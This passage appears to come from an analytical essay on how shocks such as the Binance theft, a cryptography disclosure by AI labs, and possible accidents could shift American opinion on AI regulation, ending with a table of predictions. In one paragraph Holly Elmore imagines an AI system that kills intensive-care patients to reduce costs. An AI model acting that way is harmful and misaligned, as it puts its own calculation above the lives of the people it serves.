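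Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. A news reader could reasonably see this as a story about North Korea, cryptocurrency or AI.

YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) is dated November 5, after both events. A single result cannot show a change, and this one came two days after the midterm elections. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Every poll described here was taken too early to capture any reaction to the announcement.

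Another round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey could measure the combined effect of these events. Because the survey returns to mostly the same people, a winter round would show who had changed their mind since the summer, though it could not easily show which event was responsible.

### The argument over warning shots

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe expect smaller disasters, which they call warning shots, to come first and lead to strong policy.

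On the hopeful view, people often ignore a danger they know about until a single event makes it feel real. An accident would also show worried people that others were worried too. And it could make AI a higher priority for people who already want tighter rules but care more about other issues.

The last point has the strongest evidence. About two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation, so an accident cannot add very many supporters, but it has far more room to make existing supporters care more. But most disasters raise attention without changing policy, although the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to a strong law the following year.

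Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that an event works as a warning only for people who already have a way to interpret it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has accepted another explanation or lost interest. ChatGPT worked as a warning for Elmore only because she had already thought about what it would mean for a computer to use language so well.

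The Binance theft fits this objection because people could explain it in several ways. Birkland's finding that events matter more when an organised group is ready to explain them also fits. People may also draw opposite conclusions from an event that does little damage. One person may take Anthropic's disclosure as proof that AI can get around its restrictions, and another as proof that nothing terrible happens when it does.

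The Swiss surveys count against a strong version of Elmore's objection. People with less education probably knew less about AI on average, yet they became more critical of it than university graduates did. Opposition to local data centers also grew quickly in the United States, and people can worry about their electricity bills without a theory of AI risk. Evidently, people can become warier of AI without much preparation. Her point is more convincing about safety policy, because people can become warier without knowing whether to demand testing, licences or a pause.

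An alarming event can also lead to a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans already had a vague idea that Soviet science was advancing, but the satellite made that frightening. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. A shock from AI might similarly lead governments to build more powerful systems faster.

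Sputnik is a much better comparison for a Chinese breakthrough than for an accident at an American company. It frightened Americans because a rival had succeeded, whereas an accident would be a failure of their own technology, as Three Mile Island was. After that accident, Americans became less willing to build reactors. Even after a Chinese breakthrough, the public might not want a race. In the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half of Americans called competing with China highly important, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so.

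The December announcement about cryptography could be used to argue for controlling AI models that find cryptographic weaknesses, or for making sure that the United States finds them before its rivals do.

Both the hopes and the fears may rest too much on single events. Some people worried about AI argue that no disaster is needed, because concern is growing anyway and lost jobs could turn it into political pressure. The opinion data partly support them. The decline in Jones's survey has no obvious single cause, and the event with the clearest apparent effect was the release of ChatGPT, a popular product that people chose to use. But growing concern may not lead to a law, as supporters of background checks for gun buyers have found.

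### Five predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the experiments, polls and past shocks described so far. "Support" means the share of Americans who want more regulation of AI, as in Navigator Research's polls. A change of less than four points between two polls of about 1,000 people each could easily be chance, so most of the tests require a larger change. They also require the same pollster to ask the same question before and after the event.

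| Event | Likely direction | Probable duration | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident that investigators quickly trace to AI | Support rises by 5 to 10 points | Most of the rise disappears within two years, unless there is another accident | Support has not risen by even 4 points a month later, or most of the rise remains after two quiet years |
| A celebrated medical advance | People think better of AI, but support hardly changes | A few months | Support falls by more than 5 points |
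| A crash in the value of AI companies | Trust in the companies falls, but support hardly changes | As long as the downturn | Support moves by more than 5 points in either direction within six months |
| A new federal safety law | Support for further regulation falls, while most people approve of the law | Several years, or until the next shock | A year later, most people have heard of the law but support has not fallen by 5 points |
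| A rival country takes a clear lead | Fewer people want to slow AI down, especially among Republicans | As long as the rival seems to be ahead | After three months, the share who want a slowdown has not fallen, or has fallen as much among Democrats |

The range for an accident is based partly on the sampling model, in which two new reasons for regulation raised support by nine points among people with a 6–4 split. It is also based on three school shootings, after which support for stricter gun laws rose by 7 to 15 points. The accident would probably matter most to people like Elena, who see good reasons on both sides. Pollsters could test that only if they had measured people's ambivalence before the accident.

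A medical advance would mostly confirm what people already believe, since 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research in early 2026. It would probably do little to change support for regulation. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, good news about AI affected beliefs about its benefits about five times as much as support for regulating it. This prediction is most likely to be wrong if safety rules had nearly kept the treatment from patients, because that would be an argument against the rules themselves, and participants in the experiment did not read such an argument.

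A market crash is the hardest case to predict. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, while 22% thought the amount was about right and 4% too little. A crash would seem to prove the majority right about investment, but it would provide no new information about safety. Anger at AI companies could raise support for regulation, while fear of unemployment could lower it, much as expensive gasoline helped revive support for offshore drilling. The prediction of little change assumes these effects roughly cancel out, which may be wrong.

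The prediction about a new law follows from Wlezien's thermostat model, in which new policy reduces demand for more. Poll answers about possible laws hint at the same effect. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead, according to its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). After a law passed, pollsters would need to ask whether people wanted to keep it as well as whether they wanted more. Otherwise they could mistake satisfaction with the law for declining support for regulation.

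The best evidence of how Americans would react if a rival took the lead in AI is the Politico poll, which found them divided over slowing AI down if that meant falling behind China. Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. General support for safety rules should hold up better than support for slowing down, because a country can test its models and still try to build the best ones. The effects on policy could also outlast the public's alarm. By 1960, federal spending on education was almost six times its 1953 level, largely because of the law Congress passed after Sputnik. But experts may disagree about who leads in AI, whereas anyone with a radio could learn that Sputnik was in orbit. If experts disagree, voters might believe whatever their own party's leaders say.
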